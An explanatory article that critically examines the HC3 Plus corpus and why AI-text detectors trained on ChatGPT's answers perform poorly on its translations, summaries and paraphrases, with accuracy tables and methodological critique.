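# HC3 Plus and the detection of ChatGPT's translations, summaries and paraphrases

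## What is HC3 Plus, and why was it built?

HC3 Plus is a collection of English and Chinese texts, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. Researchers use it to train and test AI-text detectors, programs that label a text as written by a human or a language model. Su, Wu and colleagues (*HC3 Plus*, 2023) built it by extending an older collection, the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus (HC3), which pairs human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. Detectors trained on HC3 recognized ChatGPT's answers almost without error. But people also use ChatGPT to translate, summarize and reword, and HC3 had no texts of that kind. Su and colleagues added them, and the same detectors did little better than guessing on many of the new texts.

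That result has two possible explanations. A detector may fail on translations because its training data had none, in which case adding them should fix the problem. Or ChatGPT's translations may be so close to human ones that even a detector trained on thousands of examples cannot tell them apart. Which explanation fits depends partly on how Su and colleagues built the corpus, especially what they counted as human text.

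### What a detector does

*A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) defines detection as a function that takes a text and returns 1 if a language model generated it and 0 if a human wrote it. A trained detector learns this function from examples. Developers usually start with a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa, which has already learned the patterns of a language from a large body of text, and add a small classification layer. They then fine-tune the model by adjusting its weights until its output matches the labels on texts of known origin. Once trained, the model converts each new text into a list of numbers, the classification layer converts those into a score, and the label depends on whether the score passes a cut-off.

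No one specifies what a detector should look for, so it can learn any feature that separates the classes in its training data, whether that is a lasting habit of the generator or an accident of how the texts were collected. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *DeBERTa-ConPara* that many detectors overfit in this way to stylistic cues and traces of one particular generator, and that their near-perfect scores on familiar text then fail to carry over to new subjects and new models.

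To see how researchers score detectors, suppose a test set has 80 human texts and 20 ChatGPT texts. A detector labels 76 of the human texts "human" and 4 "ChatGPT". It labels 6 of the ChatGPT texts "ChatGPT" and 14 "human".

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on human texts | Share of human texts with the label "human" | 76 of 80 = 95% |
| Recall on ChatGPT texts | Share of ChatGPT texts with the label "ChatGPT" | 6 of 20 = 30% |
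| Precision for ChatGPT | Share of texts with the label "ChatGPT" that ChatGPT really produced | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| Accuracy | Share of all texts with the right label | 82 of 100 = 82% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the two recalls | (95% + 30%) / 2 = 62.5% |

A program that labels every text "human" would have an accuracy of 80% in this example, so an accuracy of 82% is only slightly better. That program's balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, defines balanced accuracy the same way in its *balanced_accuracy_score* function. Many papers also report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 40% for the ChatGPT class in this example.

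### HC3, the corpus of answers

Guo, Zhang and colleagues released HC3 with their paper *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023), two months after ChatGPT's launch. The English part has 24,322 questions, with 58,546 human answers and 26,903 from ChatGPT. The Chinese part has 12,853 questions, with 22,259 human answers and 17,522 from ChatGPT.

Guo and colleagues could not afford to commission expert answers on that scale, so they took human answers from existing question-answering datasets and online encyclopedias. The Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where users explain things in simple terms, supplied 51,336 of the English human answers, nearly nine in ten. The rest came from a general question-answering dataset, medical dialogues, an investment forum and Wikipedia's entries on computer science. The Chinese sources include the encyclopedia Baidu Baike and collections on medicine,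 finance, psychology and law. To collect ChatGPT's answers, the team entered the questions on its preview website using automation tools, and opened a new conversation each time so that earlier exchanges could not influence the answer. They added "Explain like I'm five" to the Reddit questions, and for most questions they kept a single answer.

ChatGPT's English answers averaged 198 words, and the human answers 142.5. But ChatGPT used fewer distinct words, 66,622 against 79,157, in a sample with one answer of each kind per question. The vocabulary gap was wider in Chinese, at 45,168 against 75,483. Volunteers who browsed the corpus found that ChatGPT was formal, neutral and orderly, and tended to open with a definition and close with a summary. People strayed from the question, joked, wrote "LOL" and used many exclamation marks.

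Guo and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on these answers and tested it on answers they had held back. The F1 score was 99.82% in English and 98.79% in Chinese. They then deleted every sentence with a giveaway phrase, such as "AI assistant" in ChatGPT's answers or "Hmm" in people's, and trained and tested again. The scores hardly changed (99.79% and 98.14%), so the detectors weren't relying only on a few stock phrases.

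The breakdown by source hints at what that was. The English detector was perfect on the Reddit answers and weakest on the Wikipedia explanations, at about 96%. In Chinese the weakest source was Baidu Baike, at about 94%. In both, the human text is encyclopedic prose and is longer on average than ChatGPT's. Frequent ChatGPT users also had more trouble with the Wikipedia set, where they recognized only 61% of ChatGPT's answers, compared with 94% for the Reddit questions. The detectors' losses are small, but they suggest that part of the near-perfect score came from ChatGPT writing more formally than the people it was compared with.

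Text length also affected detection. When Guo and colleagues tested the English detector trained on whole answers on single sentences, its F1 score dropped to 81.89%. Training on single sentences brought it back up to 98.43%. Many of the texts that Su and colleagues later added are only about a sentence long, so a detector trained on full answers would have had some difficulty with them whatever the task.

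### Tasks that must keep a meaning

Su and colleagues call a task semantic-invariant if its output has to preserve the meaning of a source text. Translation, summarization and paraphrasing qualify, but question answering does not, because an answer has to address the question without restating it. In one of their examples, the question is when the World of Coca-Cola, a museum, was built, and it contributes almost nothing to the wording of the reply. Their other example is a news report on Pakistani schools renamed in honor of children killed in a Taliban siege. Any competent summary of it will mention the schools, the renaming and the attack, mostly in the article's own words.

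They therefore hypothesize that the source text limits what anyone can write, so ChatGPT's wording ends up closer to a human's and is harder to detect. If so, detection should get harder as the source text constrains the wording more. Translation should be the hardest case because a translator has to convey every clause, whereas the writer of a summary can still choose what to keep and how to phrase it.

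The argument has a gap. Su and colleagues illustrate it by marking the words that a source and its summary share, but a detector receives only the summary. Detection is hard because the human and ChatGPT versions resemble each other, so overlap with the source matters only to the extent that it makes those versions more alike. The paper supports this link with a handful of examples and does not measure how similar the paired texts are.

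### How Su and colleagues made the new texts

The new part of the corpus is called HC3-SI, where SI stands for "semantic invariance". Su and colleagues began with datasets in which people had already translated, summarised or paraphrased texts. They sent each source text to GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from the series behind ChatGPT, through OpenAI's API and paired its output with the human text. They acknowledge that using only one model is a limitation, and Wu and colleagues add that the prompts also lacked variety. HC3's answers came from ChatGPT's public preview website, so the new texts differ from the old ones in task and perhaps slightly in the model that generated them.

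For summaries the human text is whatever the publisher or author had supplied with the article:

- CNN/DailyMail, an English news dataset, has the highlights that accompany each story.
- XSum has one-sentence summaries of BBC articles.
- LCSTS has short summaries from the Chinese social network Sina Weibo.
- news2016 has the titles of articles from Chinese self-publishing platforms.

Some of these have an easily recognizable house style. In the paper's example, a story about McDonald's merchandise, the human highlights are short fragments ("Includes wellies, bed sheets and coats"), while ChatGPT's version is one long, complete sentence. The human text, as printed, also has a stray space before a full stop. If that quirk appears throughout the dataset, a detector could learn it as easily as a real difference in writing.

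For translation, the human text is the reference translation in data from WMT, a long-running workshop on machine translation. Su and colleagues used translations from German, French, Romanian and Chinese into English, and from English into Chinese. Their French example shows how little a translator can vary the wording. The human translator wrote that the Philippines "are not taking part in" the end of the world, and ChatGPT wrote that they "are not participating in" it. Both versions also mention an exception and "a higher authority". A reader shown only one of them would have little basis for telling whether a person or ChatGPT wrote it.

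For the paraphrasing data, Su and colleagues had ChatGPT reword HC3's own questions and used the originals as the human text, so no human paraphrased anything. ChatGPT gets roughly the same input in both corpora, once to answer and once to reword, which makes this the closest HC3 Plus comes to a controlled comparison. The main limitation is that a detector trained on HC3's answers now has to classify questions. Some of the "human" questions were also generated from a template. Guo and colleagues produced those for the encyclopedia entries with wording along the lines of "Please explain what is" followed by a term. There are 842 of these in English and 4,617 in Chinese, over a third of all the Chinese questions, and a trained detector would very easily recognize any that went into the paraphrase set.

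The paper's sample paraphrase is also puzzling. In the text labeled human, the writer asks, at some length, "What happens next if I used a debit card online" without enough money in the account. The text labeled ChatGPT has "paid" in ironic quotation marks and ends with "What now?" Guo and colleagues' description of the two styles would suggest the opposite labels. ChatGPT may have produced a chatty rewording, or the labels in the figure may be swapped, and one example isn't enough to tell which.

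### Sizes and splits

By the paper's own table, HC3-SI has 214,498 texts: 144,528 in English and 69,970 in Chinese.

| Task and source | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, CNN/DailyMail (English) | 11,160 | 1,240 | 6,000 |
| Summaries, XSum (English) | 11,158 | 1,240 | 5,994 |
| Summaries, LCSTS (Chinese) | 11,160 | 1,240 | 6,000 |
| Summaries, news2016 (Chinese) | 11,023 | 1,225 | 5,918 |
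| Translation, German to English | 11,077 | 1,231 | 4,264 |
| Translation, French to English | 11,043 | 1,227 | 5,934 |
| Translation, Chinese to English | 11,039 | 1,227 | 5,990 |
| Translation, Romanian to English | 11,035 | 1,227 | 3,960 |
| Translation, English to Chinese | 10,823 | 1,203 | 5,976 |
| Paraphrases of HC3 questions (English) | 29,233 | 3,249 | 6,000 |
| Paraphrases of HC3 questions (Chinese) | 9,702 | 1,078 | 4,622 |
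| **Total** | **138,453** | **15,387** | **60,658** |

Translations make up just over half of the English test set but about a quarter of the Chinese one, so overall scores for the two languages are not directly comparable. Su and colleagues write that the German and Romanian translation data came from WMT 2016 and the French from WMT 2014, but their tables label every language pair WMT 2019. Anyone rebuilding the corpus would have to check the released files.

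HC3 Plus combines HC3 and HC3-SI, with a tenth of HC3's training data set aside for validation. Su and colleagues describe HC3-SI as nearly twice the size of HC3. By number of texts, it is about 1.7 times as large, since HC3 has 125,230 answers. Mady and colleagues use only the English half of HC3 Plus and count 148,040 texts in its training split. They label that split as question answering, but English HC3 has only 85,449 answers in total, so the split almost certainly also includes translations, summaries and paraphrases.

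Mady and colleagues also report the class balance, which affects how to interpret accuracy figures. The English test set of new texts is almost evenly divided, with 19,047 human texts and 19,063 from ChatGPT, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are nearly equal there. The English test set of answers has 16,951 human texts and only 8,018 from ChatGPT. A program that labeled every text "human" would score 68% accuracy on the answers and 50% on the new texts.

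## How badly do detectors trained on answers fail on the new texts?

On five of the seven new datasets, the HC3 detectors labeled only 54% to 63% of the texts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Su and colleagues ran this test before training any models of their own. They took the two RoBERTa detectors that Guo and colleagues had released, one for English and one for Chinese, and tested them on a mix of human and ChatGPT texts from each dataset. For comparison, they also tested them on HC3's answers. All figures below are percentages.

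| Dataset | Accuracy | Recall, human | Recall, ChatGPT | Precision, human | Precision, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 answers (English) | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| HC3 answers (Chinese) | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Summaries, CNN/DailyMail (English) | 71 | 99 | 42 | 63 | 99 |
| Summaries, LCSTS (Chinese) | 54 | 99 | 9 | 52 | 88 |
| Translation, German to English | 56 | 66 | 46 | 55 | 58 |
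| Translation, French to English | 57 | 66 | 48 | 56 | 59 |
| Translation, English to Chinese | 63 | 76 | 49 | 60 | 67 |
| Paraphrases of HC3 questions (English) | 84 | 98 | 70 | 76 | 97 |
| Paraphrases of HC3 questions (Chinese) | 60 | 85 | 35 | 57 | 70 |

The released detectors' 99% on HC3 was measured on text they had already seen, because Guo and colleagues, who publish their models as Hello-SimpleAI, trained them on all of HC3. This makes little difference to the comparison, because Su and colleagues also trained their own RoBERTa detector on HC3's training data, and it scored 99.4% in English and 98.7% in Chinese on answers it had not seen.

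Across all the new test sets, including the four missing from the table, the second detector scored 58% on English translations, 58% on English summaries and 83% on English paraphrases. In Chinese it scored 63%, 54% and 60%. These results are close to those of the released detectors, except that 58% on English summaries is well below their 71% on CNN/DailyMail. XSum, which has one-sentence summaries, must have pulled the average down. If the second detector also scored about 71% on CNN/DailyMail, it scored about 46% on XSum, which is worse than guessing.

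### Missed summaries and wrongly accused translators

The detectors labeled most summaries as human. They recognized 99% of the human summaries in both languages, but they also labeled 58% of ChatGPT's summaries in CNN/DailyMail and 91% in LCSTS as human. When they attributed a summary to ChatGPT, they were right 99% of the time in CNN/DailyMail and 88% of the time in LCSTS.

The detectors missed slightly more than half of ChatGPT's translations. They also wrongly attributed to ChatGPT 34% of the human translations into English and 24% of those into Chinese, compared with about 1% of the human answers in HC3. When the English detector attributed a translation from German to ChatGPT, it was wrong 42% of the time.

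Accuracy barely reflects this difference. When half the texts are human and half are ChatGPT's, accuracy equals 50% plus half the gap between recall on ChatGPT texts and the false-positive rate. For LCSTS the gap is 9 − 1 = 8 points, which gives 54%. For German translations it is 46 − 34 = 12 points, which gives 56%, even though the detector wrongly flags about a third of the human translations, compared with 1% of the human texts in LCSTS.

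On paraphrases, the detectors again mistook ChatGPT's text for human writing more often than the reverse. The English detector missed 30% of ChatGPT's rewordings and flagged only 2% of the human questions as ChatGPT's. The Chinese detector missed 65% and flagged 15%. Some of those Chinese false positives may come from HC3's template questions, which open with "I have a computer-related question, please answer in Chinese" and don't sound very spontaneous.

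### How much can length explain?

Most of the new texts are far shorter than HC3's answers. When trained only on whole answers, Guo and colleagues' English detector lost about 18 points of F1 on single sentences, and their Chinese detector lost 15. The loss also varied by source. For a version trained without giveaway phrases, F1 on ChatGPT's English sentences was 93% for the Reddit questions but 27% for the general question-answering set. If Su and colleagues used a detector trained only on whole answers, length could account for a large part of their result.

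They used a different one, though. Hello-SimpleAI's model cards, the short descriptions published with each model, list the same training data for the Chinese detector and the English detector: a mix of whole answers and single sentences split from them. Guo and colleagues had tested this kind of training too, and it almost closed the gap. Detectors trained on the mix scored 98.3% on English sentences and 95.7% on Chinese ones, only one or two points below their scores on whole answers. That is far too small a loss to explain accuracies in the fifties. (The link that Su and colleagues give for their English detector leads to a Chinese question-and-answer model. This is almost certainly a slip, as a Chinese model would hardly score 99% on English answers.)

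Length may still contribute to the errors. A sentence cut from an answer reads like part of an answer, but a one-line news summary does not, so a text that is both short and unfamiliar could be harder to classify than one that is only short. Su and colleagues do not break their results down by length. ChatGPT's answers in HC3 are longer on average than people's, so a detector could also have learned to treat short texts as human. That would fit the results on summaries but not those on translations, which are also short, because the detector labelled a third of the human translations as ChatGPT's.

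### Genre and origin

Those false positives are hard to explain by preserved meaning alone. Keeping the meaning of a source can make ChatGPT's translation resemble a human one, but the human translations date from 2019 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human answers but 34% of human translations, those translations must differ from the human texts it was trained on.

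HC3's English human answers are mostly casual Reddit posts, while the WMT translations are mostly edited prose. A detector that has learned to associate careful, impersonal writing with ChatGPT will be more likely to label a professional translator's work as ChatGPT's. Su and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a later study of the same English detector supports it.

For *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT and ten other models to write news articles, recipes, film reviews and other texts from a title alone, so the models had no source text whose meaning they had to keep. ChatGPT's texts weren't short either, averaging about 330 tokens (words or pieces of words). One detector they tested was Hello-SimpleAI's *chatgpt-detector-roberta* (2023), the same program that Su and colleagues name, since its files had not changed after January 2023. Dugan and colleagues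 set the cut-off in each genre so that this detector wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, and it then caught only 66.1% of ChatGPT's. GPTZero, a commercial detector, and Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two similar language models, each caught more than 99% at the same false-positive rate. The texts were therefore easy to recognize, and the HC3 detector missed many of them because what it had learned didn't suit them.

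Genre strongly affects this detector's scores, which run from 0 (human) to 1 (ChatGPT). To keep false positives at 5%, Dugan and colleagues had to raise the cut-off to 0.987 for news and 0.998 for recipes, but could lower it to 0.219 for Reddit posts and 0.007 for abstracts of research papers. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the detector flagged 15.8% of all human texts. Abstracts, Reddit posts, reviews and poems needed cut-offs below 0.5, so fewer than 5% of those could have been flagged, and the rate for news, Wikipedia, book summaries and recipes must have averaged about a quarter. That is not far from the 34% on human translations, even though these texts were not translated. Mady, Li and colleagues, in *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026), likewise report a RoBERTa detector that recognized as human only about half of the human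 texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow and Reddit.

The results on abstracts also suggest that a lower cut-off might have caught some of the ChatGPT summaries that the detector missed, though Su and colleagues report results at only one cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, the detector would have flagged almost no human-written abstracts as generated, just as it flagged almost no human-written summaries. At 0.007, it caught 72% of the abstracts from all eleven models. Its scores still separated human from generated text fairly well, but the cut-off of 0.5 was too high.

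HC3's answers and the new texts may also come from slightly different versions of ChatGPT. That could lower recall on ChatGPT texts, but it could not cause false positives on human writing. A version difference may also lower recall on Dugan and colleagues' texts, which date from November 2023.

### Is preserved meaning the cause?

Su and colleagues hypothesize that ChatGPT's writing is harder to detect when it rewords existing text than when it writes freely. Their main evidence comes from the paraphrases, where ChatGPT reworded HC3's questions instead of answering them, and accuracy fell from 99% to 84% in English and 60% in Chinese. But the detectors had been trained on answers, so the drop could come from testing them on questions. Guo and colleagues report that people in HC3 use question marks to show strong feeling, while ChatGPT prefers connecting phrases such as "on the other hand".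 A detector could easily learn to treat a question as a sign of a human writer, and it would then classify ChatGPT's questions as human whether or not they reworded anything. To rule this out, Su and colleagues would have needed questions that ChatGPT had written freely, and they had none.

If the hypothesis is right, translations should also be the hardest to detect. In English, the released detector scores lowest on translations (56% and 57%), followed by CNN/DailyMail summaries (71%) and paraphrases (84%). With XSum included, however, summaries are about as hard as translations. In Chinese, translations are the easiest at 63%, followed by paraphrases at 60% and summaries at 54%. English paraphrases are also a problem for the hypothesis, because they are by far the easiest of the new texts to detect even though a paraphrase, like a translation, has to keep the whole meaning of its source.

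Preserved meaning may still have an effect, since it would make the human and ChatGPT versions more alike. On translations into English, the detector did treat the two almost alike, flagging 34% of one and just under half of the other. Genre would then determine whether the detector labelled most of the texts human or split them nearly evenly. Results from a detector trained only on answers can't show how much of the similarity is in the texts and how much comes from the detector's lack of training on such texts.

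### "Cannot detect" is too strong

Su and colleagues list as their first contribution a demonstration that "current detectors cannot detect semantic-invariant samples". That fairly describes how useful the detectors were for Chinese summaries and translations into English, but not for English paraphrases, where the detector caught 70% of ChatGPT's texts and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones. Even on CNN/DailyMail it caught 42% with about 1% false positives, which is poor but much better than guessing. Their statement elsewhere in the paper that detectors "have difficulty" with such texts describes the table better.

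"Current detectors" is also a broad term, since the experiment tested only two programs from one team. Mady and colleagues later found that nine other detectors did not do much better, with balanced accuracies of 45% to 67% on the English texts. The experiment does establish that a detector can be almost perfect on ChatGPT's answers and nearly useless on its translations, so a high score on answers does not show that it will work on translations. Finding out whether the translations are inherently hard to detect would require a detector trained on translations.

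## Do training on such texts and instruction tuning solve the problem?

Training on the new texts nearly solved the problem for summaries and paraphrases, but translations stayed hard to detect. Su and colleagues fine-tuned two RoBERTa detectors in each language, one on HC3's answers alone (RoBERTa-HC3) and one on HC3 Plus (RoBERTa-HC3 Plus). They built a third detector, InstructDGGC, from a model already trained to follow written instructions. The table gives each detector's percent accuracy on the same test texts.

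| Detector | HC3 answers | Translations | Summaries | Paraphrases | New texts combined (calculated) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, RoBERTa-HC3 | 99.4 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 83.0 | 62.0 | 76.8 |
| English, RoBERTa-HC3 Plus | 98.8 | 71.4 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 84.1 | 89.9 |
| English, InstructDGGC | 99.5 | 75.6 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 86.6 | 91.7 |
| Chinese, RoBERTa-HC3 | 98.7 | 62.7 | 53.7 | 59.9 | 57.4 | 67.9 |
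| Chinese, RoBERTa-HC3 Plus | 92.6 | 61.5 | 94.3 | 92.7 | 85.2 | 87.1 |
| Chinese, InstructDGGC | 92.2 | 65.2 | 94.3 | 92.5 | 86.2 | 87.7 |

Su and colleagues report every column except "New texts combined", which is the average of their accuracy figures for each task, weighted by the number of test texts in each.

### Unfamiliar texts and hard texts

Training on examples should remove most of a detector's errors if the texts were only unfamiliar, but not if the human and ChatGPT versions are alike. The problem with English summaries was mostly unfamiliarity, since adding the new texts to the training data removed 98% of RoBERTa's errors on them. It also removed 80% of the errors on paraphrases, but only about a third of those on translations. The retrained detector, RoBERTa-HC3 Plus, still mislabeled about 6,070 of the 38,142 new English test texts, and about 5,770 of these were translations.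 In Chinese, the extra training removed 88% of the errors on summaries and 82% of those on paraphrases, but it didn't help with translations. Accuracy on them fell from 62.7% to 61.5%, a drop small enough to be chance with 5,976 test texts.

A shortage of examples can't explain this. The English training data has 44,194 translation texts, about twice as many as the 22,318 summary texts. In Chinese, training on 9,702 paraphrase texts raised accuracy on paraphrases from 60% to 93%, but training on 10,823 translation texts didn't improve accuracy on translations.

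Length alone can't explain the detector's results either. Half of the English summaries in the test come from XSum, where the human text is a single sentence. Even if all of the detector's roughly 95 errors on summaries were on XSum, it would still have labeled 98.4% of the XSum texts correctly.

However, RoBERTa-HC3 Plus learned to separate ChatGPT's summaries from those of particular publishers. A house style, such as the clipped fragments in CNN/DailyMail, could have raised its accuracy on summaries to nearly 100%. A student's summary of a news article would not have that style, and Su and colleagues did not test whether the detector would recognize it as human.

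A low score is also limited evidence, because it shows only how well one detector did. When half the texts are human, the best possible accuracy is (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* is the total variation distance between the human and ChatGPT texts. This distance is 0 if every text is equally likely to come from either source and 1 if no text could come from both. InstructDGGC's 75.6% on English translations implies that *d* is at least about 0.51, but a better detector might show that it is higher. Whenever ChatGPT produces exactly the same sentence as the translator, any detector must get one of the two wrong, but Su and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

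Still, other detectors have also struggled with translations after training on them. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) trained two detectors on human and machine translations of single sentences into English. On legislative text, the kind they had been trained on, the detectors reached balanced accuracies of only 66% and 71%.

### Why translations stay hard

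Su and colleagues argue that translations are harder to detect because the source text constrains their wording more tightly than that of summaries or paraphrases. They argue that ChatGPT's summaries and paraphrases also have roughly the same meaning as the human texts but differ clearly in style, so a well-trained detector can recognize them more easily.

The trained English detector labeled 96.5% of the paraphrase texts correctly, which narrows the paper's starting hypothesis. Preserving the meaning is evidently not enough to make a text hard to detect, and the wording has to be close as well.

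The way the corpus was built also matters, since the human texts in the paraphrase set are the original questions and the human summaries often follow a publisher's format. People and ChatGPT did the most similar work in translation, where each had to turn the same sentence into one equivalent sentence. This leaves fewer differences in format for a detector to learn, so the low score on translation may partly reflect a fairer comparison. ChatGPT's paraphrases might be much harder to tell apart from human paraphrases than from the original questions used in HC3 Plus.

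### Why the overall scores mislead

The "Overall" column combines the new texts with HC3's answers. *Trace Is In Sentences* (2025), a later paper on detecting ChatGPT's texts, gives HC3's test sizes as 25,049 English and 7,696 Chinese texts. An average weighted by test size reproduces all six overall scores to within 0.02 points, so the answers make up 40% of the English test and 25% of the Chinese one. RoBERTa-HC3 labeled only 62.0% of the new English texts correctly, but its almost perfect results on the answers raise its overall English score to 76.8%.

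Even without the answers, the combined scores for the two languages are not comparable, because translations make up 53% of the new English test texts but only 27% of the Chinese ones. As a result, RoBERTa-HC3 Plus has a higher combined score in Chinese (85.2%) than in English (84.1%), even though it does worse in Chinese on every task (by 10 points on translations, 5 on summaries and 4 on paraphrases). With the English mix of tasks, its Chinese score would be about 76.7%.

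### How InstructDGGC works

RoBERTa produces a score for a text, while InstructDGGC is a generative model that takes a prompt and generates the label as a word. Su and colleagues trained InstructDGGC in two stages.

The first stage is instruction tuning, in which a model learns many tasks, each described in words, so that it can often carry out a new task from its description alone. For English, the team started from Tk-instruct, a model that Yizhong Wang and colleagues had already tuned on 757 English tasks and released in 2022. No version of a similar size could handle Chinese, so the team used Wang and colleagues' code to tune mT5, a multilingual text-generation model, on Super-NaturalInstructions, the collection of tasks behind Tk-instruct. Only 24 of the tasks in that collection were in Chinese.

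In the second stage, they trained both models further on HC3 Plus, going through the data four times. Each prompt has these parts:

- a definition of the task, which is to decide whether a machine produced the text
- two examples with their correct labels, one by a person and one by ChatGPT
- the text to be judged

In the paper's notation, this is *Out* = *LM*<sub>inst</sub>(*DEF*, *POS*, *T*), where *Out* is the label ("human" or "model"), *LM*<sub>inst</sub> is the instruction-tuned model, *DEF* is the definition, *POS* is the pair of examples and *T* is the text.

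InstructDGGC scored 1.8 points higher overall than RoBERTa-HC3 Plus in English and 0.6 points higher in Chinese. On translations it scored 4.2 points higher in English and 3.7 in Chinese, which accounts for about three-quarters of the overall gain in English and all of it in Chinese. The gain is useful, but InstructDGGC still mislabeled about one in four of the English translation texts and one in three of the Chinese ones.

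### Does instruction tuning deserve the credit?

Su and colleagues take the English improvement as evidence that models tuned on many instructions generalize well, and the better results on translations as proof that their detector is more robust. The experiment can't support either conclusion, because instruction tuning is only one of several differences between the two detectors.

InstructDGGC also starts from a different pretrained model than RoBERTa, with a different architecture. It is given two labeled examples with each text it classifies, while RoBERTa is given none. The amount of training probably differs too. InstructDGGC was trained for four passes through the data. For RoBERTa, the team followed the setup of Guo and colleagues, who used one pass in English and two in Chinese. To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, the team would have needed to train the same generative model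 on HC3 Plus with the same prompts but without the first stage. They report no such control.

There is also reason to doubt that instruction tuning helps much here, because its main benefit is on tasks a model has not been trained on, and InstructDGGC was trained on well over a hundred thousand labeled English texts for exactly this task. If the task definition is the same in every prompt, it cannot help the model tell one text from another. The examples in the prompt might help if they come from the same dataset as the text being judged, but the paper doesn't explain how the team chose them. Every kind of text in the test was also in the training data, so the results do not show how well the detector generalizes to a new kind. Leaving all the translations out of the training data, for instance, would have tested this.

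Chance is a less likely explanation for the gain on translations. InstructDGGC labeled about 850 more of the 20,148 English translation texts correctly, far too many to result from the choice of test texts. But training is also partly random, and Su and colleagues give only one result per detector. In *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators*, five training runs of a different detector had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points on the new English texts. If InstructDGGC and RoBERTa are about as stable, the 2.5-point difference between their combined scores is real, but its cause is still unknown.

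A result in the same paper weakens the case for instruction tuning. An ordinary RoBERTa model, trained for three passes over English HC3 Plus and with its cut-off tuned on validation data, had a balanced accuracy of 86.6% on the new texts. InstructDGGC's combined accuracy is also 86.6%, and the two measures are nearly equivalent on this test set. More training and a better cut-off may therefore be enough to close the gap. The choice of pretrained model can matter even more. When Mady and colleagues changed only the pretrained model, balanced accuracy on these texts ranged from 72.4% to 83.5%.

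### The weaker result in Chinese

In Chinese, InstructDGGC did no better than RoBERTa-HC3 Plus except on translations. Su and colleagues suggest that their Chinese model was not good enough at following instructions because it had too little Chinese data for instruction tuning. This is plausible, since there were only 24 Chinese tasks, compared with 757 English ones. *LLM-Detector* (2024), a paper on instruction tuning for Chinese detection, offers some indirect support, since its models trained on Chinese data did significantly better than those trained on English data. But that could equally reflect how good a model is at Chinese in general. mT5 was trained on many languages, whereas the Chinese RoBERTa model is specialized in Chinese.

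The explanation also doesn't fit the pattern of gains very well. InstructDGGC improved almost as much on Chinese translations as on English ones, despite the small number of Chinese tasks. It didn't improve on Chinese answers, summaries or paraphrases, even though RoBERTa-HC3 Plus had error rates of 6% to 7% on them, which left more room for improvement than in English.

The two detectors have different architectures and pretraining, but their accuracies are within half a point of each other on each of those three kinds of text. Both score far below the 98.7% that RoBERTa-HC3 reached on Chinese answers. Adding the new texts to RoBERTa's training data raised its error rate on those answers from 1.4% to 7.4%, compared with a rise from 0.6% to 1.2% in English. Su and colleagues conclude that a detector for a single task is easier to train than one for several, but that doesn't explain why the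 error rate rose so much more in Chinese.

RoBERTa-HC3 didn't do badly on the same test answers, so mislabeled answers can't be the reason. The shared drop suggests a problem with the Chinese training data. Some of the new texts may have the wrong labels, or a detector may learn cues from them that are misleading for answers. If so, more Chinese instruction tuning would help little, and it would be better to start by checking the training texts.

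## Does the finding still hold, and what does it mean for using detectors?

Detectors with no training on translations, summaries and paraphrases still do badly on them. In an October 2026 paper, Mady and colleagues tested nine public detectors on the English texts of HC3-SI. They took every detector with a downloadable model from the leaderboard of RAID, the benchmark by Dugan and colleagues. The table shows, in percentages, each detector's balanced accuracy on HC3's answers and on HC3-SI's English texts, and the share of RAID's AI texts it caught while flagging 5% of the human ones.

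| Detector | HC3 answers | New texts | RAID, AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperAnnotate | 99.0 | 56.3 | 64.9 |
| Desklib v1.01 | 97.9 | 56.4 | 91.2 |
| ModernBERT | 95.4 | 52.5 | 94.1 |
| MELD | 94.6 | 66.9 | 99.8 |
| e5-small-lora | 87.3 | 59.5 | 85.7 |
| TMR | 84.9 | 55.9 | 95.8 |
| BERT-tiny-4M | 69.8 | 55.6 | 84.2 |
| ADAL | 59.9 | 44.9 | 96.3 |
| RADAR | 53.3 | 49.1 | 63.9 |

Four of the nine detectors scored above 94% on answers, but none scored above 67% on the new texts. A good result on RAID did not predict a good result on the new texts either. ADAL detected 96% of the AI texts on RAID but scored 44.9% on the new texts, which means it flagged a larger share of the human texts than of ChatGPT's.

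### How much is the cut-off to blame?

Mady and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best balanced accuracy on validation data and kept it for every test set. This is close to real use, since someone checking a pile of translations doesn't know the right answers and can't adjust the cut-off to fit them. But a fixed cut-off can understate how well a detector's scores separate human from machine text, as the usual cut-off of 0.5 did with the HC3 detector on research abstracts.

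Mady and colleagues compared the fixed cut-off with the best possible one for six of their own models. Using the fixed cut-off lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 0.1 points on HC3's answers, but by an average of 4.2 points on the new texts, and 13.6 at worst. The loss was larger on the new texts because balanced accuracy there fell quickly as the cut-off moved away from its ideal value.

They did not repeat this for the nine public detectors. If each of those lost as much as the worst of the six, they would score between 58% and 80% with ideal cut-offs. A misplaced cut-off could therefore explain a good part of the failure, but most of the nine would still score far lower than they did on answers.

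### Detectors trained on HC3 Plus

Mady and colleagues' own best models, built on a pretrained model called DeBERTa, scored 83.5% to 85.8% on the new texts. The team had trained them on 1.55 million texts from HC3 Plus and several other collections. Detectors trained on HC3 Plus alone did slightly better in the same team's May 2026 paper, *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators*. BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, scored 86.0%, and RoBERTa scored 86.6%. A DeBERTa model that also received 30 measurements of each text, such as readability and vocabulary, averaged 87.3% over five training runs.

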